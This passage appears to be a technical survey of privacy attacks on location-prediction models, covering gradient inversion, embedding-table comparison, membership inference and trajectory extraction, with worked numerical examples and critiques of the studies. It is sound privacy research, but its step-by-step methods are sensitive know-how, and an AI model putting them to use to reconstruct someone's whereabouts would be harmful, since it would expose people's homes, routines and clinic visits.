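A test by Melis and colleagues shows how far the two measures can diverge. They trained a network to guess the gender of New York Foursquare users from lists of their check-ins. In each step, the attacker noted which embedding rows had changed and tested whether all the places on a particular user's list were among them. A list that was in the training batch always passed the test, so recall was 1 throughout. Precision depended on how many users' lists were in the batch:

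| Lists per batch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 1 |

Larger batches changed more rows, so more lists from outside the batch passed by chance. A PMF update comes from only one person, so it does not mix different people's places. But PMF's noise and default output change rows for places the person never visited, and the risk score does not count the resulting mistakes.

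Without precision figures, the results with strong noise are hard to interpret. If the noise scattered 234 records evenly over Tokyo's 3,021 cells, they would land in about 7% of the cells, and so in about 7% of the visited ones. At ε = 0.1, the attack still found 38% of the visited cells. It may have marked far more cells than there were records, or favoured popular places that many people visit, or the noise may have been weaker than the kilometre assumption implies.

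The score also treats a near miss as a complete failure. An attacker who marks the cell next to someone's home gets no credit, even though the guess still reveals the neighbourhood. At ε = 5 per kilometre, only 36% of noisy points are within 250 metres of the true location, but 89% are within 750 metres.

Feng and colleagues quantified both the attack and the protection in their risk figures, but only with a measure they call "just a simple proxy of the real attack risk". Belal and colleagues nevertheless write that Feng and colleagues quantified neither.

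### Combining several noisy copies

The noise protects less each time a phone uses it. Andrés and colleagues show that n independent reports, each with parameter ε, together guarantee privacy only at level nε. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015) describes ε as a budget that each use consumes.

PMF uses up this budget in two ways. It adds separate noise to each record, so every repeat visit to the same office uses more of the budget. According to the pseudocode, the phone also makes a new noisy copy each time the server chooses it. With PMF's default settings, the average Tokyo phone uploaded about six models.

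Suppose the owner has ten records at the office. Six uploads then reflect 60 noisy points around it. At ε = 1 per kilometre, the noise moves each point 2 kilometres on average, but the average position of all 60 is typically about 300 metres from the office. For two possible offices 500 metres apart, the bound on the ratio of probabilities grows from 1.65 for a single point to exp(30), or about ten trillion, for all 60.

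A real attack would be less precise than this calculation because the server sees changed rows, not the noisy points themselves, and must separate the points around the office from those around home. Feng and colleagues did not test an attacker who combines rounds.

A phone could stop the privacy loss between rounds by drawing the noise for each record once and reusing it, so that the server would get the same false places every time. The server could still average the ten office records within one upload, unless the phone also used the same noisy point for every visit to the office.

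Other federated systems disguise the uploaded rows instead of the records. In *Privacy-Preserving Individual-Level COVID-19 Infection Prediction via Federated Graph Learning* (2023), each phone mixes the embeddings of places its owner visited with those of randomly chosen places, and adds noise to all of them before upload. Without the noise, the server could pick out the visited places by their non-zero gradients. *Graph Federated Learning for Personalized Privacy Recommendation* (2025) also adds noise to the embeddings of recommended items before upload. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists shared model updates as a source of leakage in federated recommenders.

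### The parts trained on true records

Group optimisation adds no noise to the time embeddings or the LSTM. Feng and colleagues left out the LSTM because they regard neural networks as black boxes and think it is very difficult to extract useful information from a recurrent network's weights or changes in them. Their reported ε therefore covers at most the location embedding table, not the whole upload.

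The time embeddings are the easiest part to read. They form a table with one row for each of the 48 half-hour slots, and the network uses the table only for inputs, so the simple row comparison works. It shows at which times of day the owner has records. For example, changes in the rows for 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. could point to someone who works nights.

The LSTM's input weights depend on the true locations themselves. Each of its four matrices W₁ to W₄ multiplies the input vector xₜ. If δₜ is the error signal that reaches one of them from the loss at step t, the gradient of that matrix is

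∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors the phone fed into the network. Melis and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such gradients can reveal a layer's inputs. In PMF, 64 of the 74 numbers in xₜ come from applying tanh to the true location's embedding. The server knows the whole embedding table, so it can calculate these 64 numbers for every cell and check which cells could have produced the gradient.

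For a small example, let each location's part of the input have three numbers:

| Cell | Input vector | Third number equals the sum of the other two? |
|---|---|---|
| Home | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | Yes |
| Station | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Yes |
| Office | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | No |
| Noodle shop | (0.8, −0.4, 0.1) | No |
| Cinema | (−0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | No |

If the phone fed in only home and the station, the rows of the gradient might be 2 × home − station = (1, −0.5, 0.5) and home + station = (0.5, 0.5, 1). In both rows, the third number is the sum of the first two, as it is in any mixture of home and the station. The vectors for the other three cells don't fit this pattern, so the server can rule those cells out. Mathematically, the rows lie in the span of the visited locations' vectors.

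*DAGER* (2024) uses this test to recover text from the gradients of Transformer language models. It shows that when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, the true input vectors lie in the span of the gradient, while random vectors almost surely do not. Because of rounding error, the attack accepts a candidate if its distance from the span is below a small threshold.

The condition would hold for the average user in all three PMF datasets, who visited 29 places in Tokyo, 22 in Los Angeles and 48 in Beijing, all fewer than the 64 dimensions. The noise would not help, because it does not affect the records that train the LSTM. Holding the table fixed even makes the test easier, because each place then has the same input vector throughout that part of the training.

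None of these studies ran the test on PMF, and it could fail for some users or settings. Someone with more than 64 places could fill all the dimensions, and every cell would then pass. PMF also uses dropout, which sets random entries of a vector to zero during training. The PMF paper does not say where dropout is applied. If it is applied to the LSTM's inputs, the altered vectors would no longer match the ones the server calculates.

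Newer attacks relax some of these requirements. *TIGER* (2026) adjusts the input vectors until they fit the spans from several layers, instead of checking candidates one by one against a threshold. According to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), this makes TIGER more robust to noise in the gradients. However, both TIGER and DAGER work on Transformers, and other exact methods need activations with many zeros, which PMF's tanh does not produce.

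The LSTM also learns the order of the true records. Suliman and Leith exploited this in Gboard after recovering the set of typed words. Starting from one of these words, they repeatedly used the uploaded model to predict the next, allowing only words from the set, until they had whole sentences. They ranked the sentences by how much more likely they were under the uploaded model than under the one the server had sent. A server could rank possible trajectories in PMF similarly. The reconstructed sentences were better when the phone had trained for many epochs, and PMF trains for only one. However, Suliman and Leith sometimes recovered good sentences after a single step by exaggerating the difference between the two models.

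## Reconstructing coordinates from gradients

The attacks on PMF's tables check a fixed list of cells against a phone's update. A predictor that takes latitude and longitude as input has no such list, but its updates still depend on where the phone has been. An attacker can search for coordinates that would have produced the same update, a technique called gradient inversion.

### Searching for data that match a gradient

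*Deep Leakage from Gradients* introduced the method for images and text. The server knows the model it sent out, and it receives the gradient ∇W that the phone computed from a private input x and the correct answer y. It makes up an input x′ and an answer y′, calculates the gradient ∇W′ they would have produced, and measures the mismatch:

D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

It then adjusts the made-up data, x′ and y′, in small steps to reduce D. The model's parameters stay fixed during this search, unlike in ordinary training, which adjusts them to fit the data.

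Take a tiny model that predicts where someone on a straight road will be next, ŷ = wx + b, with positions in kilometres. Let w = 1 and b = 0, and let the loss be ½(ŷ − y)². The slope of the loss is (ŷ − y)x for w and ŷ − y for b. A phone whose owner went from kilometre 2 to kilometre 3 would send the gradient (−2, −1). The server might try these guesses:

| Guess (x′, y′) | Gradient of the guess | Mismatch D |
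|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 5 |
| (1, 3) | (−2, −2) | 1 |
| (1.5, 3) | (−2.25, −1.5) | 0.31 |
| (2, 3) | (−2, −1) | 0 |

Only the true pair brings the mismatch to zero. The server could skip the search here, because dividing the first number of the gradient by the second gives the starting position, −2 / −1 = 2. The same division works for a single record in any network whose first layer is fully connected and has a bias.

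Batches of records are harder to reconstruct. N records can appear in N! different orders without changing the gradient, and *Deep Leakage from Gradients* reports that a plain search converged too slowly for batches. Adjusting one made-up record at a time solved this for small batches of images, although larger batches still needed more steps. The conference's meta-review of the paper warned that the attack might not be plausible where phones batch their gradients.

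The experiments also tested the attack only on networks with random parameters, as at the start of training, but the paper claims that the attack can happen at any time during training. For movement data, the attack's results turned out to depend heavily on the stage of training.

### Adding knowledge about movement

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*, adapted the search to trajectories. Their attack, ST-GIA (spatiotemporal gradient inversion attack), works as follows:

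1. In the first round, it starts from a random location. In each later round, it starts from the location it recovered in the round before, because people move continuously and are unlikely to have gone far.
2. It adjusts the made-up location to reduce the mismatch between the gradients. After each adjustment, it moves any point that has left the road network to the nearest point on a road.
3. It averages the locations it has recovered for the same record in different rounds.

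Averaging the recovered coordinates reduces the error if the individual errors point in different directions, but a single bad recovery can shift the average a lot. If nine recoveries are correct and the tenth is 3 kilometres off, the average is 300 metres off.

An improved version, ST-GIA+, replaces the road network with suggestions from a language model. GPT-3.5 receives the places already recovered, up to 40 from the longer history and five recent ones, and predicts the five most likely next places. The attack then moves the result of the gradient search to the nearest of the five. ST-GIA+ also changes the final step by discarding outliers and averaging only the group of recovered trajectories that most resemble each other.

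Both versions take a rough position from the gradient and correct it with outside knowledge, so the quality of that knowledge matters. Zheng and colleagues also tried DeepMove as the source of suggestions, and a model trained on the same New York data as the federated model helped more than one trained on records from a mobile app. They warn that a badly matched predictor can make the attack perform worse. GPT-4o helped no more than GPT-3.5, perhaps because they reused prompts written for the older model.

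### How close the attacks came

Zheng and colleagues chose 100 random users from each of three datasets: New York buses, Tokyo Foursquare check-ins and Gowalla check-ins. They selected trajectory points roughly ten minutes apart. They ran each experiment 100 times and allowed the search at most 200 steps per attack. The table shows the average distance between the true and the recovered locations. The published tables give no unit, but metres fit the rest of the paper:

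| Round | New York: Deep Leakage | ST-GIA | ST-GIA+ | Gowalla: Deep Leakage | ST-GIA | ST-GIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 17 | 17 | 68 | 22 | 22 |
| 10 | 193 | 65 | 61 | 344 | 107 | 94 |
| 20 | 684 | 217 | 203 | 914 | 263 | 224 |
| 30 | 1,094 | 569 | 537 | 1,591 | 751 | 664 |
| 40 | 1,878 | 967 | 862 | 2,295 | 991 | 945 |
| 50 | 3,070 | 1,563 | 959 | 3,130 | 1,693 | 1,247 |

At the start of training, even the general-purpose attack came within 70 metres on average. By round 50, every attack was typically a kilometre or more off. As the model's predictions improve, its gradients shrink and contain less information about the records. Zheng and colleagues therefore also propose a defence that adapts its noise to the risk in each round.

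The language model made no difference in round 1, when it had no recovered places to work from. It shortened the distance by about 5% to 15% in rounds 10 to 40, and by much more in round 50, from 1,563 to 959 metres in New York and from 1,693 to 1,247 metres on Gowalla. Restricting the answer to plausible places can prevent very large errors, so the average may fall a lot without the attack finding many more true locations.

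Zheng and colleagues count a location as leaked if the reconstruction is less than 500 metres away. On both datasets, ST-GIA's average error was below that limit in round 20 and above it by round 30. The average does not show what share of the locations leaked, because errors can differ widely between records.

The comparison with other attacks is not clear-cut. InvGrad, an earlier attack that compares only the directions of the two gradients, performed worst, missing by almost 10 kilometres in New York in round 50. But Zheng and colleagues stopped it after 200 steps, and they note that it typically needs more than 20,000 to become reasonably accurate.

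### Why late rounds offer limited protection

The decline in reconstruction accuracy in later rounds protects a phone's owner only if the phone has not already sent an update based on the same records. An honest-but-curious server can store every update it receives. If it recovered a record to within 20 metres in round 1 but reconstructs it poorly in round 50, it can keep the early result, which would be better than averaging the two.

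In PMF's default Tokyo set-up, the server picks 400 of 2,293 phones in turn each round. If all phones are available, each uploads its first model by round six, when the global model has had little training. Gradient inversion would then be near its strongest against everyone who took part from the start. People who join once the model is well trained are better protected, as are records that a phone collects later.

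### Which predictors leaked more

Zheng and colleagues ran ST-GIA+ against four predictors: a plain LSTM, PMF, DeepMove, and STAN, which uses two layers of attention. After the same number of rounds, the attack recovered locations less accurately from DeepMove and STAN than from the LSTM and PMF. The researchers attribute this to attention-based models converging faster, so that their gradients contain less information by the time of the attack.

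Comparing the models at the same training round cannot confirm that DeepMove leaks less because it converges faster, since the models differ in both architecture and training progress. A better test would be to attack them at the same training loss or gradient size. If DeepMove then leaked as much as the LSTM, faster convergence would explain the original difference. If it still leaked less, its design must make the search harder, perhaps because attention mixes many earlier records into each prediction, so more combinations of locations produce similar gradients. Attacking all four models in round 1, before any has trained, would provide a second check.

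If convergence is the explanation, DeepMove offers little extra privacy, because its early updates are as exposed as other models'. Choosing an attention-based predictor for privacy would make sense only if the second explanation is right.

PMF's position next to the plain LSTM is less surprising, because PMF's own LSTM trains on the true records. Zheng and colleagues do not report the noise level used for PMF, so the comparison cannot show how much PMF's noise hinders the attack.

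### From coordinates to cell numbers

ST-GIA searches by adjusting a made-up latitude and longitude in small steps. PMF and DeepMove, as originally published, take numbered locations as input, so the search would have no intermediate values between cell 412 and cell 413. Zheng and colleagues define a record as a time, a latitude and a longitude, but do not explain how they adapted the two models to this input. Their results therefore apply most directly to predictors that take coordinates as input.

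Feng and colleagues tried feeding coordinates into PMF and found no clear gain in accuracy. Leaving coordinates out removes the most direct route for this attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* recovered words, which are also discrete, by searching for their embeddings. It started from random vectors, adjusted them until they produced gradients that matched the shared ones, and replaced each vector with the word whose embedding was nearest. After 30 steps, most of three test sentences were readable. An attacker on PMF could in principle search for location embeddings in the same way and look up the nearest cell. Unlike comparing embedding tables, this would also recover the order of the visits, since the LSTM processes them in sequence.

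A small error in coordinates leads to a place nearby, but a small error in an embedding leads to a place with a similar role in people's movements, which may be on the other side of the city. In the earlier example, home had the embedding (−0.50, 0.20) and the cinema (−0.80, 0.20). If the search ended at (−0.68, 0.20), the attacker would choose the cinema, although the owner had been at home. Snapping to roads would not correct this error, but a language model's list of likely places might help.

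Keeping some parameters private can also hinder the search. *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that reconstructions in federated recommenders become inaccurate when each user's vector stays on their device, because the server no longer knows the whole model. PMF's personal adaptor does not have this effect, because it is not part of federated training, and the server knows every parameter that is.

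The test data also differ from ordinary phone records. Buses follow fixed routes on roads, which suits both the road-snapping step and the language model, and Zheng and colleagues describe the bus data as more regular than people's movements. Gowalla is the more relevant test for people, and ST-GIA's average error there was larger than on the bus data in every round reported, though only slightly in round 1 (22 metres against 17). But few people check in every ten minutes, so selecting check-ins that close together in time probably favours unusual bursts of activity. People also check in from inside buildings and parks, where moving a point to the nearest road makes it less accurate.

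### What averaging over a batch hides

Zheng and colleagues describe local training as a single step per round. A real phone usually combines many records in each batch and takes several steps before uploading, which obscures each record's contribution to the gradient. *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps* (Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in a related task, predicting mobile signal strength from latitude and longitude. Phones train the network on measurements they take as their owners move around.

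The attacker searches for one location per update, so it cannot recover every point in a batch. Bakopoulou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the first layer, it recovers a weighted average:

x_rec = Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢ

Here xᵢ is the location of record i, and gᵢ is the slope of that record's loss with respect to a bias in the first layer. In the tiny road model, gᵢ is the prediction error. Suppose the batch contains a move from kilometre 2 to 3, with an error of −1, and another from kilometre 6 to 9, with an error of −3. The attack recovers (−1 × 2 − 3 × 6) / (−1 − 3) = 5. The true average of the two starting points is 4, but the attack gives more weight to the record with the larger prediction error.

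The formula also shows why the attack fails once the model has converged. A well-trained model errs in both directions, so the errors nearly cancel in the denominator. If the two errors are −1 and 0.8, the attack recovers (−2 + 4.8) / (−0.2) = −14, far outside the stretch of road where the person was. When Bakopoulou and colleagues trained on the same week of data in every round, the gradients approached zero after about round nine. In the worst case, the recovered point was a kilometre from the batch average.

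Bakopoulou and colleagues took their main data from seven phones on a 3-square-kilometre university campus. They attacked the person with the most measurements, whose weekly batches contained about 3,500 points. In one example, with a single training step on one week's batch, the attack ended 20 metres from the batch's true average location. It reached the same point from 20 different starts, whereas the starting point clearly affected the results of ST-GIA. One likely reason is that Bakopoulou and colleagues allowed up to 400,000 search steps, while Zheng and colleagues allowed only 200.

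People spend most of their time in a few places, so the average of the coordinates in a batch often lies close to one of them, though it may reveal little about where someone was at a given moment. If 80% of a batch comes from home and 20% from an office 2 kilometres away, the average is 400 metres from home. Over many rounds, the recovered points gather around the places where the person spends the most time.

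To compare whole sets of points, the researchers used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the recovered points would have to move to match the true ones. A low value means a successful attack:

| What the server receives | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|
| One training step on each hour of data | 5.3 |
| One training step on each week of data | 7.6 |
| Five passes over each week, in batches of 20 | 9.7 |
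| The same, with specially chosen records | 15.2 |
| Random points on the campus, for comparison | 21.3 |

Hourly updates revealed the person's route in some detail. Weekly updates hid the route but still showed home and work, even after five training passes in small batches. PMF makes only one pass per round, so its local training alone is unlikely to hide such places.

The specially chosen records come from a method called Diverse Batch. The phone groups its measurements into clusters by location and trains on only one point from each, so a week at home counts no more than a short walk. This moved the average away from the places the person visited most, with little loss in the accuracy of the signal predictions, although the phone used less than 1% of its data. The method would hardly suit a next-location predictor, which needs consecutive records to learn moves, and the average Tokyo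 user in the PMF data had only 234 records.

The attack was much less reliable on sparser data. In a London dataset covering about 5,000 square kilometres, Bakopoulou and colleagues combined short uploads into the trajectories of artificial users and attacked one of them. The attack ended outside the permitted area 65% of the time with one training step per round, and about 90% of the time with federated averaging. An attacker can restart a failed search, but each attempt takes time. The attack did slightly better when the other users moved around differently from the target, probably because the shared model then converged more slowly.

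### When there is nothing to average

Averaging hides locations only if the records in a batch come from different places. In *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied users who each stay at one spot. Their model predicts how well a signal from an aerial base station reaches the ground. It divides the area into 3-metre cells and learns the height of a virtual obstacle in each.

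A user's measurements affect only the cells underneath the paths between the user and the base stations. All these paths meet at the user, so cells near the user tend to receive the largest gradients. The attacker needs no search and can take an average of the cells' positions cₘ, weighted by the size of their gradients Gₘ:

p_rec = Σₘ |Gₘ|^ν cₘ / Σₘ |Gₘ|^ν

A larger ν gives more weight to the cells with the largest gradients. With ν = 1, three cells at 0, 3 and 6 metres with gradients of 6, 3 and 1 give an estimate of 1.5 metres.

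In a simulated city with 100 users, the attack's typical error was 7 to 9 metres in the first epoch, 17 to 23 metres in epoch 100 and 27 to 31 metres in epoch 200, depending on ν. Always guessing the centre of the simulated area would give a typical error of about 122 metres, so the attack was still informative late in training. Because the area measured only 300 by 300 metres, the figures do not show how the attack would perform across a whole city. Tian and colleagues also propose a way of adding noise that misleads this attack.

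Next-location data fall between these two cases. A commuter's batch includes several places, as on the campus, but someone who spends the day at home may send an update with nearly every record at the same location. Averaging would then protect the person least on the days when the data reveal most clearly where they live. Like the radio map, PMF also has some parameters that belong to particular places, so an attacker can read the location embedding table directly without relying on a search.

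### Newer attacks on larger batches

The limit of one recovered location per update arises partly because the attack by Bakopoulou and colleagues looks for only one. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses dictionary learning to separate the records in a batch, representing each item in a dataset as a combination of only a few elements from an initially unknown set. This removes much of the difficulty that its predecessor, SPEAR, had with larger batches. Like the other exact methods, however, it is poorly suited to PMF's tanh units.

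Other attacks also use better knowledge of the data, as ST-GIA does with roads. *TS-Inverse* (2025) attacks federated models that forecast time series such as electricity use, and favours reconstructions with regular cycles and trends. Daily routines would offer similar clues about a person's movements. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to agents that learn by acting in an environment. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have also used generative models to improve reconstructions and combined leakage from several rounds. Bakopoulou and colleagues had treated each round separately, but noted that using the links between rounds could strengthen attacks.

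An attacker also has to know which reconstructions to trust. In the campus experiments, the researchers could measure the error because they had the true locations, but an attacker running the server would know only that the search had converged on a location. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack whose results the attacker can verify.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many published attacks depend on simplified networks or idealised training conditions that differ substantially from modern deployments. The tests on movement data also used idealised conditions, with 100 users, trajectory points at regular intervals and a single local step. A more realistic test would train a PMF-style network on numbered cells for a full epoch on each phone, attack the first update and report how many of the recovered places were wrong.

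## What a finished model reveals to those who can query it

Attacks that compare embedding tables or invert gradients require a client's update. An outsider who can only query the finished model can still learn something about the training data if the model assigns unusually high probabilities to people's real movements.

### Why training leaves traces of individuals

Every training step raises the probability that the model assigns to the moves in its training data. Thousands of people contribute to the probability of a common move, such as leaving a large station for the office district, so it reveals little about any of them. But if only one person in the data goes from a certain block of flats to a certain clinic, the probability of that move depends mostly on that person's records. A model has memorised a record if it assigns that record a higher probability than equally plausible ones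 from outside its training data.

For language models, researchers usually measure memorisation by planting a made-up secret, such as a random number, in the training data and checking how strongly the model prefers it to other random numbers. A language model can do its job without learning the number. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, argue that movement data are different, because the habits a predictor has to learn are themselves private. They therefore compare real trajectories with one another:

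1. They describe the pattern of a three-day training trajectory without its locations, for example by the distance and direction of each move.
2. They collect at least 100 trajectories with a similar pattern that the model has never seen.
3. They rank the training trajectory among these by the probability the model gives to each.

If the model did not favour its training data, about 10% of the training trajectories would land in the top tenth of their rankings. Kouam and colleagues trained a small LSTM on 2,000 trajectories from each of three sets of phone records:

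| Data | Locations | Training trajectories in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 965 | 67% |
| Shanghai | 2,939 | 21.8% |
| YJMob100K | 30,785 | 88.9% |

Training stopped when the loss on held-out data stopped improving, so this standard precaution against overfitting did not prevent memorisation. The YJMob100K figure is probably also due to how little data the model had. With 2,000 trajectories in a region of 30,785 cells, many of the comparison trajectories must have passed through cells that the model had rarely or never seen, and it would rank them low for that reason alone. A model trained on far more of the region's users would probably show a smaller gap.

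The LSTM memorised people's places more than the details of their routes. When the researchers altered four-hour stretches of the Shenzhen trajectories, for example by shuffling the order of the stops, the model usually did not favour the original.

### Who can query the model

*Where Have You Been?* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of attacker. One is a business partner, such as an advertiser, that pays a company like Foursquare or Yelp for access to its model. The other is an employee of a company that has deleted its users' trajectories, as its retention policy requires, but kept the model.

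Federated training adds the other participants to those who can query the model. In PMF, they all receive the finished network, so any of them can query it without limit and without the company noticing. *United We Defend* (2026) describes attacks that track a record's loss, or the model's confidence in it, across global models saved from several rounds. These attacks work better than those that examine updates.

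Cai and colleagues designed four attacks on models that recommend the next point of interest. They tested the attacks on GETNext (based on a Transformer), LSTPM (based on an LSTM) and a plain recurrent network. The training data were check-ins in New York, from 1,070 Foursquare users at 4,556 places and from 1,419 Gowalla users at 2,559 places. The models take a user identifier and a trajectory as input, and the attacker sees the score for every place.

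### Extracting places and trajectories

To find a person's most visited place, the attacker needs only that person's user identifier. The attacker submits a single random place as the person's trajectory, with the time set to midday. A random place gives the model little information about where the person is going, so the model relies on what it has learned about the user. The attacker does this 50 times with different places, averages the scores and picks the place with the highest average. In a small trial with ten users, 32.5% of such queries returned the user's most visited place, although it made up only 18.7% of their data.

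To extract a trajectory, the attacker also needs to know where it starts, perhaps from seeing the person there. The attacker then looks for the continuation with the highest probability under the model, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to sequences from their training data. A sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. With 4,556 possible places at each step, checking every three-place continuation would mean scoring 4,556³, or about 95 billion, sequences, so the attacker uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial sequences at each step.

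Suppose the attacker keeps the two most probable sequences at each step. From the office, the model gives the noodle shop a probability of 0.5, the station 0.3 and the cinema 0.2, so the attacker drops the cinema. The most likely next place after the noodle shop is the office again, at 0.4, and the most likely after the station is home, at 0.9. The route through the station is now more probable, at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 against 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although the noodle shop was the more likely first stop. Cai and colleagues kept 50 sequences. They counted an extraction as correct only if all four places matched a sequence in the user's training data.

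The table shows how often each attack succeeded with one guess and with five:

| Data | Model | Model's top-1 accuracy | Most visited place, one guess | Five guesses | Trajectory, one guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | GETNext | 34% | 33.0% | 64.9% | 7.7% | 20.1% |
| | LSTPM | 25% | 53.1% | 80.9% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| | Recurrent network | 24% | 26.3% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
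| Gowalla | GETNext | 16% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| | LSTPM | 15% | 42.9% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| | Recurrent network | 10% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Cai and colleagues compare these rates with picking a place at random, which would succeed about 0.04% of the time. This is a weak baseline, because an attacker who always named the busiest places in New York would also beat it without learning anything about a particular user. Still, popularity alone is unlikely to explain a 53% success rate with one guess.

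The researchers see a general trend for more accurate models to leak more, but the table only partly supports this. LSTPM was less accurate than GETNext, yet it leaked the most visited place more often on both datasets.

Longer trajectories are harder to extract, because each step adds another chance of error and the known starting place has less influence on later steps. Even so, one guess in thirteen was exactly right for GETNext on Foursquare. The attack works with a modest number of queries, so a query limit would have to be strict to stop it.

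### Testing whether someone visited a place

Membership inference starts from a suspicion, for example that a certain user has been to a certain clinic. Besides the user identifier and the place, the attacker needs a shadow dataset, a collection of movement records similar to the training data. Cai and colleagues adapted an existing method, the likelihood-ratio attack:

1. The attacker trains 64 models on shadow data that include the suspected visit, and 64 on data that don't.
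2. The attacker asks every model about the place and records how confident it is, as a score s.
3. The scores from each group give a normal distribution, with means μ_in and μ_out and variances σ²_in and σ²_out.
4. The attacker asks the real model the same question and checks which distribution its score fits better.

The result is the ratio of the two probability densities at the real model's score:

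Λ = p(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(s | μ_out, σ²_out)

For a small example, let both distributions have a variance of 1:

| Place | Mean score with the visit | Mean score without it | Real model's score | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Large station | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

For the clinic, the densities are proportional to exp(−0.2²/2) = 0.98 if the visit was in the data and exp(−1.8²/2) = 0.20 if it was not, so the score is about five times as likely if the visit was in the data. For the station, the test barely distinguishes the two cases, because the model was trained on thousands of other visits there and one more hardly changes it.

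A ratio of 5 multiplies the attacker's initial odds by five. If the attacker first thought there was a one in ten chance that the person went to the clinic, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9. That is a probability of 36%, so the person still probably didn't go.

The models expect a trajectory as input, but the attacker doesn't know where the person was before the suspected visit. Cai and colleagues therefore query each model with ten random earlier places at each of ten times of day. For each time, they average the model's confidence over the ten places. They then keep the highest average, hoping that one of the times is close to the real one.

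On both datasets, the attack clearly beat random guessing against all three models. For Foursquare, *Where Have You Been?* plots the share of real visits the attack found at a false-positive rate of 10%. The plot's scale runs from 50% to 100%, which suggests that the attack found more than half of the visits, whereas random guessing would find 10%.

These tests used equal numbers of visited and unvisited places, but a person has not been to most of the places in a city. The average Foursquare user in the data had 59 check-ins and so had visited at most 59 of the 4,556 places. An attack that finds half of the visited places at a false-positive rate of 10% would flag about 30 visited places and 450 unvisited ones if it were run on every place. It is much better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to searching for unknown visits.

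### Testing whether a trajectory was in the training data

The fourth attack applies the same test to a whole trajectory. The attacker must already know the user identifier and every place and time in the trajectory, and must have a shadow dataset. Because the input is complete, the attacker does not need to invent earlier places. The model makes a prediction after every step, and the attacker averages the model's confidence over all these predictions.

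This attack also beat random guessing, but by less than the test for single places, and it weakened as trajectories got longer. Someone who already has the whole trajectory learns only that it was in the training data. That is of little use to a stalker, but more useful to a person who suspects that a company trained on their records without permission, or to an auditor, a use that Cai and colleagues suggest.

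Longer training made trajectory extraction and both membership tests more successful, because the model fitted its training data increasingly closely. The search for the most visited place worked best around when the model converged and then declined, because it relies on general habits, which an overfitted model represents less well. Stopping training early therefore weakens three of the attacks but could leave the model most vulnerable to the fourth. None of the defences Cai and colleagues tried stopped all four attacks without considerably reducing accuracy.

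Attackers may also see less in practice than in these experiments. He and colleagues point out that many recommenders show only a short ranked list, without scores. They also note that two people with similar histories can receive similar recommendations even if only one was in the training data, so a good match does not prove membership.

### Who is most exposed

Cai and colleagues looked for features of users, places and trajectories that went along with successful attacks:

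| Attack | More successful for |
|---|---|
| Most visited place | No pattern found |
| Trajectory from a known start | Users with few distinct places |
| Visit to a place | Places with few visitors or few check-ins nearby |
| Whole trajectory | Users with few check-ins, few distinct places, or few or short trajectories; trajectories that seldom cross other people's |

The model's best guess for the next location is more often right for someone who goes to only a few places, because there are fewer options. The membership tests depend on how much one record changes the model, and a record changes it most when nobody else supplies similar ones. A visit to a village surgery is therefore easier to confirm than a visit to a big hospital. The attack that infers a user's most visited place shows no such pattern, so users cannot judge from any of these features whether they are safe from it.

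In the test on whole trajectories, people with few check-ins were less safe than people with many, even though the company knows less about them.

Kouam and colleagues found that the LSTM memorised people with regular habits most. They sorted the Shenzhen trajectories into three groups by how repetitive and varied the movements were. Nearly all the training trajectories in the most routine group (9.5% of the total) were in the top tenth of their rankings. Memorisation was much weaker in the most exploratory group (25.2%).

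This is compatible with the finding that unusual records are easiest to detect, because the two studies measured different things. People with a routine visit the same few places many times, which gives the model more chances to learn those places. Records are unusual when few other people visit the same places. Someone who commutes every day between two remote villages has both a routine and unusual records, and would be exposed for both reasons.

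### Working backwards from a personal model

A model tuned to one person does not need a user identifier, since everything the tuning adds is about that person. Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021), in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, studied such models on a university campus. They trained a general LSTM on the wi-fi records of 200 students and then adapted it separately to 100 others. The adaptation raised building-level top-1 accuracy from 53% to 61%, which gives a service a reason to personalize its models.

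In one scenario, a student's phone personalizes the model and keeps the records, but the service provider can query the model. The model predicts the student's next building from their two previous stays. The provider knows where the student is now and wants to find out where they were before. It can try to do this with a model inversion attack, which uses a model's output to infer its input.

For every possible earlier place i, the provider calculates

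pᵢ × f(current place | i)

where pᵢ is the share of visits the person makes to place i, and f is the model's confidence in the current place if the person came from i. Suppose a student is at the gym:

| Earlier place | pᵢ | Confidence in the gym | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormitory | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Library | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Clinic | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The dormitory is the most common place, but the library is the best guess.

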